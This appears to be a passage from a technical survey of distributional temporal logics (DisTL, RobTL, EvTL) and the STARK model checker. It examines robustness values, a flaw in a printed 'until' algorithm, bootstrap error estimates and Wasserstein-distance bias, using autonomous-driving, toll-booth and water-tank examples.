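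For the running example, let "safe" be the distribution in which the gap is 28, 32, 36 or 40 metres, each with probability 1/4. Let "tailgating" be the same for gaps of 8, 12, 16 and 20 metres. Suppose four runs have gaps of 24, 32, 36 and 36 metres at some step. The penalty ρ_gap is the share of the desired 40 metres that is missing:

| Sorted gap penalties | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
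| Safe | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| System | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Tailgating | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| Increase from safe to system | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Increase from system to tailgating | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.45 |

The system is worse than "safe" by 0.05 and better than "tailgating" by 0.45. A requirement for a whole drive adds time operators:

□[10,40] target(safe, ρ_gap, 0.1)

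□[0,40] brink(tailgating, ρ_gap, 0.3)

The target formula allows the car ten seconds to settle. After that, its gaps may be shorter than the safe ones by at most 0.1, or 4 metres, on average. The brink formula requires the gaps to be longer than tailgating gaps by at least 0.3, or 12 metres, on average throughout the drive.

DisTL can also limit the crash probability directly. Let "no crash" be the distribution that puts all its probability on c = 0. Its distance to the system's distribution is then the probability that the car has crashed, so □[0,40] target(no crash, ρ_crash, 0.02) allows crashes in at most 2% of runs. RobTL needs an artificial perturbation to express such a bound.

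The user can also take the stated distribution from data. If μ is the distribution of gaps at step 12 before a software update, the target formula at step 12 limits how much worse the gaps may be afterwards. If μ comes from nominal runs and the system's runs are perturbed, the distance is the same as in RobTL. This comparison requires a separate μ for each time step.

### Values from −1 to 1

A DisTL formula has a value from −1 to 1, rather than being true or false like a RobTL formula. Castiglioni and colleagues call this value the robustness of the system with respect to the formula. It serves the same purpose as robustness in STL, but applies to distributions rather than single runs.

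| Formula | Value at step τ |
|---|---|
| ⊤ (always true) | 1 |
| target(μ, ρ, q) | q − W(μ, S_τ) |
| brink(μ, ρ, q) | W(S_τ, μ) − q |
| ¬φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two values |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| ◇[a,b] φ | the largest value of φ from step τ + a to τ + b |
| □[a,b] φ | the smallest value of φ from step τ + a to τ + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | for each step t from τ + a to τ + b, take the smaller of ψ at t and the lowest value of φ from τ + a to t − 1; the value is the largest of these results |

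At t = τ + a there are no earlier values of φ to consider, so ψ alone determines the result for that step.

A positive value means that the system satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it does not. At 0, a formula and its negation have the same value. The inequalities in the definitions of "target" and "brink" count this case as acceptable.

In the table of gaps, the target formula has the value 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 and the brink formula 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.15. Each value is how much worse the driving could become before the formula failed. The two are not directly comparable because they have different upper limits. A target formula's value can never exceed its tolerance, so even a perfect driver scores only 0.1 here. For the brink formula, a driver can be better than "tailgating" by at most 0.65, the average penalty of "tailgating", so a brink formula with q = 0.7 would be impossible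 to satisfy.

### Why brink is not the negation of target

Avoiding a hazardous distribution is not the opposite of aiming for it, because the distance W is asymmetric. The formula ¬target(μ, ρ, q) has the value W(μ, S_τ) − q and brink(μ, ρ, q) has the value W(S_τ, μ) − q, which would be equal if W were symmetric. The negated target formula requires the system to be worse than μ by more than q, whereas the brink formula requires it to be better by more than q.

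A driver that keeps a 40-metre gap in every run is better than "tailgating" by 0.65, so brink(tailgating, ρ_gap, 0.3) has the value 0.35. It is not worse than "tailgating" at all, so ¬target(tailgating, ρ_gap, 0.3) has the value −0.3, which means that the safest driver fails the negated target formula.

Castiglioni and colleagues attribute the difference between brink(μ, ρ, q) and ¬target(μ, ρ, 1 − q) to the asymmetry of the distance. Even with a symmetric distance, however, these formulas would generally have different values, W − q and W − (1 − q). Comparing brink(μ, ρ, q) with ¬target(μ, ρ, q) isolates the effect of the asymmetry.

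The one-sided distance also makes "target" weaker than its name suggests. The toll-booth example calls for stopping positions that follow a bell curve around the booth. A vehicle that stopped exactly at the booth in every run would also satisfy the target formula, since it would be no worse than the bell curve. To require closeness in both directions, a user can write

target(μ, ρ, q) ∧ ¬brink(μ, ρ, q)

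because the second part limits how much better the system may be. Even this compares only penalties. If the penalty is the distance from the booth, stopping 3 metres short and 3 metres past it count the same.

A driver can satisfy a brink formula even if it sometimes crashes and the hazardous distribution contains no crashes. Suppose a driver keeps a gap of 40 metres in 90% of runs, but in the other 10% it has crashed and the gap is 0. It is still better than "tailgating" by 0.57, because the long gaps in most runs outweigh the crashes, so it easily satisfies the brink formula with q = 0.3. A user should therefore combine a brink formula on the gap with a separate limit on crashes.

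### When a result carries over to another driver

Engineers often test one version of a system and deploy another. For example, a network may lose some precision when they compress it for the car's computer. Castiglioni and colleagues prove a bound on how much such a change can affect the value of a DisTL formula.

Fix a penalty ρ and a finite set OT of observation times that includes every step the formulas examine. For two systems A and B, let E(A, B) be the evolution metric, the largest distance from A to B at any step in OT. The symmetrised evolution metric is the larger of E(A, B) and E(B, A). According to the theorem, it equals the largest difference between the values of A and B over all DisTL formulas that use only the penalty ρ and all steps in OT:

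sup |value of φ for A − value of φ for B| = max{E(A, B), E(B, A)}

The proof has two parts. The difference cannot exceed the symmetrised metric because of the triangle inequality. For a target formula,

W(μ, B_τ) ≤ W(μ, A_τ) + W(A_τ, B_τ)

so B's value is at most W(A_τ, B_τ) below A's. Exchanging A and B gives the bound in the other direction, and the argument for brink formulas is similar. In the appendix to the paper on EvTL, Castiglioni and colleagues extend the bound to all formulas, one operator at a time. Negation only changes the signs of both values, and taking a maximum or minimum cannot increase the largest difference.

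Some formula reaches the bound. If E(A, B) is the larger of the two metrics and occurs at step τ, a formula whose target is A's distribution at that step has the value q for A and q − W(A_τ, B_τ) for B. These values differ by exactly E(A, B).

So if A satisfies a formula by a margin at least as large as the symmetrised metric, B's value is at least 0. Suppose A is the original network, B is the compressed one, and A has the gaps in the table at every step from 10 to 40. A's value for the target formula is then 0.05. If the symmetrised metric is 0.03, B's value is at least 0.02, so B satisfies the formula too. The same metric applies to the brink formula over these steps, for which A's value is 0.15, so B's is at least 0.12.

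If the symmetrised metric is 0.08, the theorem does not determine whether B satisfies the target formula:

| Driver | Distance from "safe" | Value of the target formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, 3.2 m closer than A in every run | 0.13 | −0.03 |
| B, 3.2 m farther back than A in every run | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The symmetrised metric is stricter than necessary here. The inequality above limits the loss in B's value by how much worse B is than A, regardless of how much better B may be. The same holds for brink formulas, so E(A, B) alone is enough for any formula that does not negate them. For the car that drives farther back, E(A, B) is 0, so that car satisfies every such formula about the gap that A satisfies.

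In practice, estimating the distance from A to B requires runs of both systems, and anyone with enough runs of B could check the formula on B directly. The theorem is more useful when there are many formulas, since one distance covers all those with the same penalty, or when a mathematical argument bounds the distance without simulation. The theorem also implies that DisTL cannot distinguish two drivers whose penalties have the same distribution at every step, even if they do badly in different traffic situations.

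### The vehicle at the toll booth

Castiglioni and colleagues tried DisTL on their toll-booth vehicle, whose hand-written controller either accelerates or brakes at every step. The vehicle starts 10,000 m from the booth at 25 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². They simulated N = 100 runs and set ℓ = 10, which gives 1,000 samples of each stated distribution.

Their position requirement is

φ₁ = □[τ₁,350] target(μ_pos, ρ_pos, ε)

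where μ_pos is a normal distribution centred on the booth and ρ_pos is the remaining distance divided by a number that changes during the drive. They evaluated φ₁ for every τ₁ from 250 to 280, with tolerances ε of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

Much of the pattern follows from the definitions. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.3 raises the value by 0.2, apart from sampling error, so the curves for the three tolerances are parallel. A later τ₁ cannot lower the value, because "always" then takes the minimum over fewer steps.

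In a rough calculation with one-second steps and the latest possible braking, the vehicle is still about 450 metres from the booth at step 250, travelling at 40 metres per second. The divisor is then 2,500, so the penalty is 0.18. With τ₁ = 250, the formula must fail for a tolerance of ε = 0.1, but this step is acceptable for ε = 0.3. A requirement on the final position should not accept a vehicle at full speed 450 metres away, so τ₁ must be late enough to exclude the approach, which ends in this calculation when the vehicle stops at about step 271.

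The formula for the penalty also needs an absolute value, because half of a normal distribution centred on 0 consists of negative distances, which would otherwise have negative penalties.

Their second formula adds a requirement on the speed:

φ₂ = ◇[0,h] (target(μ_sp, ρ_sp, 0) ∧ target(μ_pos, ρ_pos, ε))

Here μ_sp puts all its probability on a speed of 0, and ρ_sp is the speed divided by 40. At some step, the vehicle must be stationary in every run and close enough to the booth. The value of φ₂ was 0.0 at every step from 0 to 350.

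Castiglioni and colleagues acknowledge that a value of 0 usually gives no information about how much a system could change before its verdict changed, but they argue that 0 is the best possible value here. The tolerance for the speed is 0, so that part of the formula can never have a positive value. They take 0.0 to mean that the vehicle meets the requirement, but that the slightest change could make it fail.

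The paper correctly states that 0 is the maximum, but a value of 0 is weak evidence that the vehicle stopped correctly. The speed penalty lasts for h steps and the position penalty for 351, and each is 0 afterwards. At any step after both have ended, the speed part has the value 0 and the position part has the value ε for every vehicle. If h is 350, "eventually" reaches such a step whenever the evaluation starts at step 1 or later. By the definitions, φ₂ then has the value 0 even for a vehicle that never brakes.

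A better version would extend both penalties to the last step the formula examines. It could also use a small positive speed tolerance. A tolerance of 0.01 would allow an average speed of 0.4 metres per second and give a stationary vehicle a positive margin.

### An error in the printed algorithm

The algorithm that Castiglioni and colleagues print for "until" gives another reason to doubt the 0.0. Its inner variable stores the lowest value of φ so far, its outer variable stores the best result so far, and both start at 0.0.

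The inner variable can only fall, so it is never above 0. The algorithm then takes the smaller of this variable and the value of ψ, so the result is also never above 0. The outer variable keeps the larger of its old value and this result, so it stays at 0. As printed, the algorithm returns 0 for every "until" formula. "Eventually" and "always" abbreviate formulas with "until", so their values would also be 0.

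The inner variable should start at 1, the highest possible value, and the outer one at −1, the lowest. Correcting only the inner variable would make the algorithm return 0 for every violated formula, and correcting only the outer one would mean that no formula could have a positive value.

There is also a smaller discrepancy. In the definition, φ has to hold only before the step at which ψ holds, but the printed loop includes that step. A short example shows the effect of both errors:

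| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of φ | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Value of ψ | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |

By the definition, φ U[0,2] ψ has the value 0.2 at step 0, because φ holds at steps 0 and 1 and ψ holds at step 2. If the starting values are corrected but the loop is left as printed, the algorithm returns −0.1, so the formula appears to fail. The algorithm as printed returns 0. The extra step does not affect "eventually" and "always", where φ is ⊤.

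Castiglioni and colleagues had printed the same algorithm in the conference preprint, so the error did not arise in the final typesetting. They also state in the paper that the algorithm's result converges to the exact value as the number of runs grows, but that cannot be true of the printed version, because more runs would not change the 0.

STARK itself may work correctly. If it followed the printed algorithm, φ₁ would also have been 0 for every tolerance, and comparing three tolerances would have been pointless. quasylab's description of the tool covers checking RobTL formulas but not DisTL, so it doesn't show whether STARK follows the printed algorithm. A user can test this by checking "eventually ⊤", which should return 1.

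### EvTL, ProbSTL and related logics

DisTL grew out of EvTL (Evolution Temporal Logic), which has the same target and brink formulas. In EvTL, Castiglioni and colleagues also multiply each distance by a discount factor that may fall over time. A falling factor makes target formulas easier to satisfy late in a drive and brink formulas harder. With a factor of 0.5, for example, a driver that is worse than "safe" by 0.16 counts as worse by only 0.08, which is within a tolerance of 0.1. A driver that is better than "tailgating" by 0.45 counts as better by only 0.225, which is less than the required 0.3. DisTL avoids this by omitting the discount.

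EvTL's algorithm for "until" also sets its results to 0.0 at first, but it overwrites them before using them, so the error in the starting values does not arise.

Castiglioni and colleagues tested EvTL on their three water tanks, which can hold levels from 0 to 20 and should stay at 10. One requirement has a form that would also be useful for driving. If the level in any tank comes too close to a hazardous distribution just below the maximum, all three tanks must return to safe distributions within 20 steps. A version for the ego car is

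□[0,30] (¬brink(tailgating, ρ_gap, 0.3) → ◇[0,5] target(safe, ρ_gap, 0.1))

If the distribution of gaps comes too close to the "tailgating" distribution, it must be close to the "safe" distribution within five seconds. This requirement can hold even if the car never recovers in some runs. If one run in twenty tailgates all the time and the others keep a 40-metre gap, the distribution as a whole never comes close enough to "tailgating" to trigger the requirement.

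The tanks also show that a penalty can be nearly the same for different hazards. Their penalty is the distance from level 10 in either direction, divided by 10. All three tanks start empty, with a penalty of 1, while a nearly full tank has a penalty of about 0.97. At step 0 the formula therefore scores the empty tanks as if they were about to overflow.

The nearest alternative to DisTL is ProbSTL (Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic). *Incremental reasoning in probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (Tiger and Heintz, 2020) extends STL with statements about probabilities and predictions. Its example is a delivery drone that must stay more than 3 metres above the ground. Because the drone's sensors are imprecise, its best altitude estimate may be above 3 metres when the probability that the drone is actually that high is only 0.90. The formula □(Pr(altitude > 3) ≥ 0.99) would then detect a violation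 that an ordinary STL formula would miss. Another version uses the predicted altitude two seconds ahead to give the drone time to react.

ProbSTL formulas are true or false, and their probabilities describe uncertainty about one drone during one flight. DisTL's distributions cover all possible runs of a system, which Castiglioni and colleagues consider the main difference. They designed DisTL for offline verification, whereas ProbSTL monitors a system while it is running. The two could complement each other for a learned driver, with DisTL testing whether the policy generally keeps safe gaps and a ProbSTL monitor in the car checking whether the gap two seconds from now will exceed 10 metres with probability at least 0.99. Tiger and Heintz point out that such a monitor relies on predictions that never underestimate the risk of a violation.

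Older logics also describe how a distribution changes from step to step. Castiglioni and colleagues distinguish DisTL from two of them, which require a finite set of states and give only a true-or-false result. In the same line of research, *Omega-regular Verification and Control for Distributional Specifications in MDPs* (2025) combines a Markov decision process with an automaton that represents the requirement. It searches for a certificate, a mathematical object that proves that a given strategy meets the requirement, and can also construct a suitable strategy. A certificate would be stronger evidence than an estimate from samples, but the method needs the decision process as input, whereas DisTL can work with recorded runs from highway-env.

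## Estimating distances from simulations, and the error

STARK estimates the distances in a formula from simulated runs, so its verdict depends on the number of runs and on how it handles random error.

### From simulated runs to a verdict

Take the earlier requirement about a single sensor error of 3 metres in the first 30 seconds:

□[0,30] (Δ(G[0,10] <ρ_gap, high@0) ≤ 0.02)

In the algorithm that Castiglioni and colleagues give for RobTL, the user chooses two sample sizes, N and ℓ. With N = 100 and ℓ = 10, the check goes as follows:

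1. Work out the horizon of the formula, which is 40 steps.
2. Simulate 100 nominal runs and store the data state of each run at every step.
3. For an error at step τ, copy each of the 100 data states stored for that step ten times. Apply the perturbation to the 1,000 copies and simulate them onwards.
4. At each step from τ to τ + 10, compute the gap penalties of the nominal and perturbed runs and sort both lists. Match each nominal penalty with ten perturbed ones and average the increases, counting decreases as 0.
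5. Take the largest of these 11 averages, as G requires, and compare it with 0.02.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every τ from 0 to 30. The formula is true if all 31 comparisons hold.

In step 4, for example, there might be two nominal runs with penalties 0.1 and 0.3, and two perturbed copies of each, with penalties 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 overall. The algorithm matches the nominal 0.1 with the first two perturbed penalties and the nominal 0.3 with the last two. The increases are 0, 0.1, 0 and 0.2, so the estimated distance is their average, 0.075. Sorting discards which run each copy came from, so the algorithm may compare a copy with a different run.

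The DisTL algorithm draws ℓN samples from the stated distribution instead of simulating perturbed runs, and compares these samples with the N runs of the system.

By definition, the perturbed distribution at a step includes the change made at that step, but the printed RobTL algorithm stores each data state before perturbing it and simulating the next step. The runs are the same, so the gap distances in the example do not change. The difference matters only for variables that the perturbation changes directly.

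The order can matter a great deal for those variables. The premise of the earlier adaptability formula limits the distance at the moment of the perturbation, but the printed algorithm then compares the nominal runs with exact copies of themselves, so the premise holds however large the perturbation is. In the engine example, the environment overwrites the falsified temperature reading before the algorithm stores the next data state, so the measured error would be 0 throughout the attack. The published results for warnings and stress do not depend on this order. quasylab's description of STARK does not specify the order, but a user can test it with a perturbation that sets the crash flag to 1 at step 0. The crash distance at step 0 should then be 1 minus the share of nominal runs that have already crashed.

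### What a check costs

Castiglioni and colleagues report that, with k steps and |Var| variables, the nominal simulation takes on the order of kN·|Var| operations and one perturbed simulation takes on the order of kℓN·|Var|. Estimating one distance takes about ℓN·log(ℓN) operations, mostly for sorting.

These formulas assume that the computation needed to simulate one step grows in proportion to the number of variables. This does not hold for a neural policy, because the computation for each decision depends on the number of weights, which are fixed and so are not variables. The total computation is still the number of simulated steps times the computation per step.

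In the example, the nominal runs take 4,000 steps. The printed algorithm continues every perturbed run to the horizon, so the perturbed runs take 40,000 steps for an error at step 0 and 10,000 for one at step 30. For all 31 starting times, they take 775,000 steps, or about 215 hours of simulated driving. Stopping each perturbed run after the ten seconds that the formula examines would reduce the total to 310,000 steps.

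Nested time operators can add further computation. The expression G[0,10] G[0,10] <ρ_gap refers to 21 different time steps, but evaluating it directly from the definition computes 121 distances because the inner intervals overlap. Castiglioni and colleagues note that this direct method can take time exponential in the size of the formula. Working backwards from the last step and reusing results already computed makes the time linear in the size of the formula and the length of the runs.

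### Convergence without an error bound

Castiglioni and colleagues (2021) prove that the estimated distance converges almost surely (with probability 1) to the true distance as N grows. This holds because the distributions of the samples converge to the true distributions and the penalty is continuous and bounded.

The theorem assumes independent samples from each distribution, and the 2021 algorithm simulates the two systems separately. The later RobTL algorithm copies data states, so perturbed runs with the same origin are not independent. The estimate still converges, because the N groups of copies are independent and the law of large numbers applies to the groups.

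However, convergence alone does not bound the error for any finite N. A program that returned 0 for every N below a million and the usual estimate after that would also converge. The 2021 paper examines finite samples only for the average water levels in the three tanks, not for the distances. Castiglioni and colleagues calculate z-scores, which divide each error by its expected size. They find z-scores within ±1.96 for N = 1,000 and conclude that this N is already enough to give their results with 95% confidence. But z-scores should stay in that range about 95% of the time for any reasonably large N, so finding them there does not show that the errors are small.

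### The bootstrap and the verdict "unknown"

One could measure the random error by repeating the whole simulation many times and observing how much the estimate varies. The bootstrap imitates this without new simulations by drawing new samples from the existing one. Castiglioni and colleagues use it as follows:

1. Draw N penalties at random from the N nominal ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some occur several times and others not at all. Draw ℓN from the ℓN perturbed ones in the same way.
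2. Compute the distance between the two new samples.
3. Repeat this m times to get the distances W₁, …, W_m.
4. Compute their mean W̄ and their standard deviation SE.
5. Report the interval W̄ ± 1.96 · SE for 95% confidence.

The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution. The interval for a larger expression comes from applying its operators to the ends of its parts' intervals. For example, if the distance has the interval from 0.01 to 0.03 at one step and from 0.02 to 0.025 at another, the larger of the two distances has the interval from 0.02 to 0.03.

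They tested this on the engine attack, using the largest increase in warning probability over 111 time steps. They evaluated it at 51 starting points, with 50 and with 100 resamples. The 2022 preprint contains an earlier version of the same experiment:

| Version | Resamples | Largest width | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 preprint | 50 | 0.00957 | 0.00803 |
| 2022 preprint | 100 | 0.00948 | 0.00838 |
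| 2024 paper | 50 | 0.00939 | 0.00807 |
| 2024 paper | 100 | 0.00903 | 0.00793 |

Doubling the number of resamples made the average interval slightly wider in the preprint and slightly narrower in the paper. This is expected, because extra resamples only make the estimate of the spread more precise. Reducing the spread requires simulating more runs. In the preprint, Castiglioni and colleagues reasonably conclude that 50 resamples are enough for these experiments.

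Neither version gives N or ℓ for the engine. If nominal runs almost never trigger a warning and about 5% of perturbed runs do, an average width of 0.00807 suggests roughly 11,000 independent perturbed runs.

A three-valued version of RobTL uses these intervals. A basic formula is "unknown" if its threshold lies inside the interval, and otherwise true or false as usual. With a threshold of 0.02, for example, an interval from 0.012 to 0.018 makes "distance ≤ 0.02" true, one from 0.015 to 0.024 makes it unknown, and one from 0.023 to 0.031 makes it false.

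Larger formulas follow the usual rules for three truth values. "False and unknown" is false, because it would be false whether the unknown part were true or false, while "true and unknown" is unknown. The formula with □[0,30] is therefore false if any of its 31 parts is false, true if all are true, and unknown otherwise. According to quasylab, STARK has separate commands for checks with two and with three truth values, so a user can get a "true" that ignores the random error.

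Castiglioni and colleagues give no such intervals for DisTL, so their published values for the toll-booth vehicle come without any measure of error.

### Why not the more accurate bootstrap?

Castiglioni and colleagues acknowledge that their bootstrap can be biased. A more accurate version, BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), adjusts the interval for bias and skew. They rejected it as infeasible because it needs at least about 1,000 resamples for each distance, and their formulas require thousands of distances.

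The computing time depends on the formula, though. The gap requirement involves 341 distances, 11 for each of 31 starting times, so 1,000 resamples would mean sorting about a thousand numbers 341,000 times. An ordinary computer does each sort in well under a millisecond, so the whole calculation should take less than six minutes. Simulating 775,000 steps of traffic with a neural policy could easily take longer. BCa would still not solve every problem, because the ordinary version also draws the copies as if they were independent.

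### Why the estimates are too high on average

Castiglioni and colleagues do not test their estimate on cases with a known answer. The simplest such case is a disturbance that changes nothing. For example, if the penalty is 0 or 1 with equal probability both with and without the disturbance, the true distance is 0.

With one nominal and one perturbed run, there are four equally likely outcomes. The estimate is 1 if the nominal penalty is 0 and the perturbed penalty is 1, and 0 in the other three cases, so its average is 1/4.

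With 100 independent runs of each kind, the estimate is the positive part of the difference between two sample rates. That difference varies around 0 with a standard deviation of √(2 · 0.25/100), or about 0.071, and its positive part averages 0.071/√(2π), or about 0.028. The average is above 0 because random differences in the harmful direction count in full, while those in the other direction count as 0. With 10,000 runs of each kind, the average falls to 0.0028. For a graded penalty spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is about 0.022 with 100 runs of each kind.

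The same thing happens for any two distributions, because the Wasserstein distance is a convex function of them. The distance between random samples is therefore, on average, at least the true distance. *Centered plug-in estimation of Wasserstein distances* (2022) reports the same upward bias for a common variant, the squared Wasserstein distance. It adds that the bias does not shrink in proportion to the true distance, so it can dominate the estimate when the two distributions are close.

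Whether the bias is on the safe side depends on the formula:

| Formula | Effect of an estimate that is too high |
|---|---|
| RobTL, distance ≤ threshold | may reject a robust driver |
| RobTL, distance ≥ threshold | may confirm an effect that does not exist |
| DisTL, target | value too low, so the driver looks worse |
| DisTL, brink | value too high, so the driver looks safer |

The last row is the most worrying for safety, because brink formulas describe hazards. The formula for a successful attack on the engine contains both kinds of RobTL limit, a lower limit on stress that becomes easier to meet and an upper limit on warnings that becomes harder to meet.

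Taking the largest distance over many steps increases the bias. Suppose the fair 0-or-1 penalty is independent at each of 40 steps. With 100 runs of each system, the largest of the 40 estimates averages about 0.15, even though the two systems are identical. Penalties in real traffic change more slowly, so the effect should be smaller there. The operator F has the opposite effect because it takes the smallest estimate.

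The bootstrap does not correct the bias, because it resamples data that already contain sampling error and centres the interval on the mean of the resampled distances. For one step with the fair penalty, this centre averages about 0.040, compared with 0.028 for the original estimate. According to a normal approximation, the interval is still wide enough to contain the true distance of 0 in about 97% of cases, but its coverage falls to about 91% when the true distance is close to the standard error of 0.071. The stated 95% is therefore only approximate, even for one step and independent runs.

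### Copies that share a past

Ten copies of one data state start in the same traffic with the same past, so if one crashes after a sensor error, the others are more likely to crash too. But the published bootstrap draws from all 1,000 perturbed penalties one at a time, as if they were independent. It also draws the nominal penalties separately, even though each nominal run shares a past with its copies.

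This dependence does not affect the interval widths published for the engine. All engine runs start from one fixed data state, and the algorithm makes the copies at step 0, so the copies share no random history. On the highway, though, most of the randomness may come from the other cars' starting positions and speeds. If the traffic then follows fixed rules and the perturbation is not random, all ten copies of a run are identical, and the 1,000 perturbed runs contain no more information than 100.

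Suppose no nominal run crashes and a brake fault causes a crash in 10 of the 100 traffic situations. Then 100 of the 1,000 copies crash, and the estimated distance is 0.1. The published bootstrap gives an interval of about 0.08 to 0.12, while one based on 100 independent situations would run from about 0.04 to 0.16. With a threshold of 0.13, the published method returns "true", although the correct verdict is "unknown". The bootstrap interval is too narrow by a factor of √10, so it would contain the true distance only about 46% of the time.

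The interval can also be too wide. Suppose half of the nominal runs have penalty 1 and half have penalty 0, and the disturbance changes nothing. Every copy then behaves exactly like its original, so the estimated distance is 0 with no random error. But the bootstrap draws the two groups separately, which creates differences between them and gives an interval from about −0.04 to 0.08. A threshold of 0.02 lies inside this interval, so the verdict is "unknown".

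Most cases fall between these extremes. Let r be the correlation between the penalties of two copies of the same run and σ² the variance of one penalty. The average penalty over all copies then has variance

(σ²/ℓN) · (1 + (ℓ − 1) · r)

The published bootstrap leaves out the second factor, which is 5.5 when ℓ = 10 and r = 0.5. In that case, if the nominal penalty hardly varies, the interval is too narrow by a factor of about 2.3. If the disturbance has no effect, however, the difference between the perturbed and nominal averages has only 1 − r times the variance that separate resampling implies.

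As ℓ grows, the variance in this formula approaches r·σ²/N, not 0. More copies help when the perturbation or the later traffic is very random, but only more nominal runs add new traffic situations.

### Intervals over many time steps

A 95% confidence interval for one distance can miss the true distance 5% of the time. The more intervals a formula uses, the more likely it is that at least one misses. Castiglioni and colleagues apply an expression's operators to the endpoints of its intervals but do not adjust the confidence level for the number of steps.

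For the two identical systems with a fair penalty and 100 independent runs of each, the interval for one step lies entirely above 0 in about 2.9% of cases. Over 40 independent steps, the probability that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.971⁴⁰, or about 69%, so the combined interval for G contains the true value of 0 only about 31% of the time. With a threshold of 0.02, a harmless disturbance would get the verdict "false" rather than "unknown" in about 42% of checks.

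Independent steps are an unfavourable case. The crash flag, for instance, never resets, so the crash distances at neighbouring steps come from almost the same data, and their intervals tend to miss the true values together. The coverage of the combined interval then stays closer to that of a single interval, but it is not guaranteed to reach 95%.

A simple correction uses the union bound, under which the probability that at least one interval misses is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. For the 111 steps in the engine study, 5% per step adds up to more than 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. If each interval instead has a 0.05/111 chance of missing, the total is at most 5%. The factor 1.96 then becomes 3.51, which would widen the average engine interval from about 0.008 to 0.014. This increase is modest, but the larger factor relies on the normal approximation far out in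 the tails, where it is least reliable.

### Resampling whole runs

A better bootstrap for this problem would resample whole runs. It would draw N of the N nominal runs with replacement, keep each run together with all its copies and time steps, and compute the complete expression, including G. Repeating this shows how much the final value varies. The method preserves the dependence between copies, between nominal and perturbed runs, and between time steps. It also gives one interval for the whole expression, so the user does not have to combine 11 or 111 separate ones. A formula with □ still compares several such expressions with thresholds, and the union bound can cover these comparisons.

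Whole-run resampling does not remove the upward bias. A user can gauge its size by checking the same expression with the perturbation "nil", for which the true distance is 0 at every step. If "nil" gives an estimate of 0.015, an estimate of 0.018 for the sensor error is little evidence of harm. The copies should use fresh random numbers in both cases, so that their random errors are comparable.

### Bounds that hold for a finite number of runs

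*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) shows that many statistical model checkers use unsound methods, which miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. This is often because they rely on the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many samples are roughly normally distributed. The RobTL interval relies on a similar approximation, so it is not sound either. Like the textbook interval for the grid agent, it runs from 0 to 0 if no nominal or perturbed run crashes.

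Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means*, use a stronger tool, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality. Let F(x) be the probability that a penalty is at most x, and F̂(x) the share of k independent runs for which this is so. With probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by at most

Δ = √(ln(2/δ) / (2k))

for all x at once. They use the inequality for quantities such as quantiles and the average of the worst outcomes, not for Wasserstein distances, but the extension is short. For penalties between 0 and 1, the distance in RobTL and DisTL equals

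W(μ, ν) = ∫₀¹ max{F_μ(x) − F_ν(x), 0} dx

If the estimate of F_μ is off by at most Δ₁ everywhere and that of F_ν by at most Δ₂, the estimated distance is off by at most Δ₁ + Δ₂. If each of these two bounds fails with probability at most 0.025, the combined bound holds with 95% confidence. With 1,000 independent runs of each kind, the error is then at most about 0.094. An error of at most 0.01 requires about 88,000 runs of each kind.

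This bound is loose because it covers every possible distribution, but the number of runs it requires grows slowly with the number of time steps. Combined with the union bound, it covers 40 steps at once with about 161,000 runs of each kind, less than twice as many as for one step. The perturbed runs must be independent of one another, so the user should make only one perturbed copy of each nominal run. A copy may depend on its own original, since the argument treats the two groups separately.

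For fixed δ, the DKW bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, as Hoeffding's bound does. Budde and colleagues estimate the average of the lowest 30% of outcomes in a model of collecting coupons. Their interval runs from 4.56 to 10.14 with 100 simulations and from 7.28 to 9.21 with 1,000. Ten times as many simulations narrowed the interval by a factor of 2.9, close to the predicted √10, or about 3.2.

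The distances in RobTL and DisTL share this rate because the penalty reduces each data state to one number. With independent runs, the average size of the error is at most (1 + 1/√ℓ)/(2√N), whatever the distributions are. The error of a Wasserstein distance computed directly on data states with d ≥ 3 variables generally shrinks only like N^(−1/d). For the six variables of the running example, halving the error would take 64 times as many runs instead of four times as many. *Centered plug-in estimation* mentions that smoothing the distributions or comparing them along one direction at a time can avoid such slow rates. A penalty function has a similar effect, but it ignores any differences between data states that don't change the penalty.

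When a verdict is "unknown", Castiglioni and colleagues suggest changing the parameters of the formula or simulating more runs. Adding runs until the verdict becomes true or false makes errors more likely, because each new check of the data is another chance to stop on a misleading result. Budde and colleagues (2024) warn about a similar procedure, adding runs until the interval is narrow enough. Even an interval method that is sound for a fixed number of runs can lose its guarantee this way. A sound alternative is to allocate part of the permitted 5% error to a small first sample, use that sample to choose the number of runs for a second, and accept the second sample's verdict even if it is still "unknown".

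## The highway study with the STARK tool

ABZ is a conference on formal methods that describe a system as a set of states and the steps between them. For the June 2025 meeting in Düsseldorf, Michael Leuschel and colleagues set a case study called "Safety Controller for Autonomous Driving", in which a neural network drives a car in highway-env. The proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods*, contain five case study papers. Betancourt and Castiglioni used STARK, while other participants proved theorems about the driving or corrected the agent's actions as it drove.

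### The driving task

The main requirement is that the ego car never collides. In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues worked with a single-lane version of the task, in which the agent accelerates and brakes, and a multi-lane version, in which it can also change lanes. The organisers supplied agents they had trained, which Bombarda and colleagues call unsafe, so a useful check should be able to fail them.

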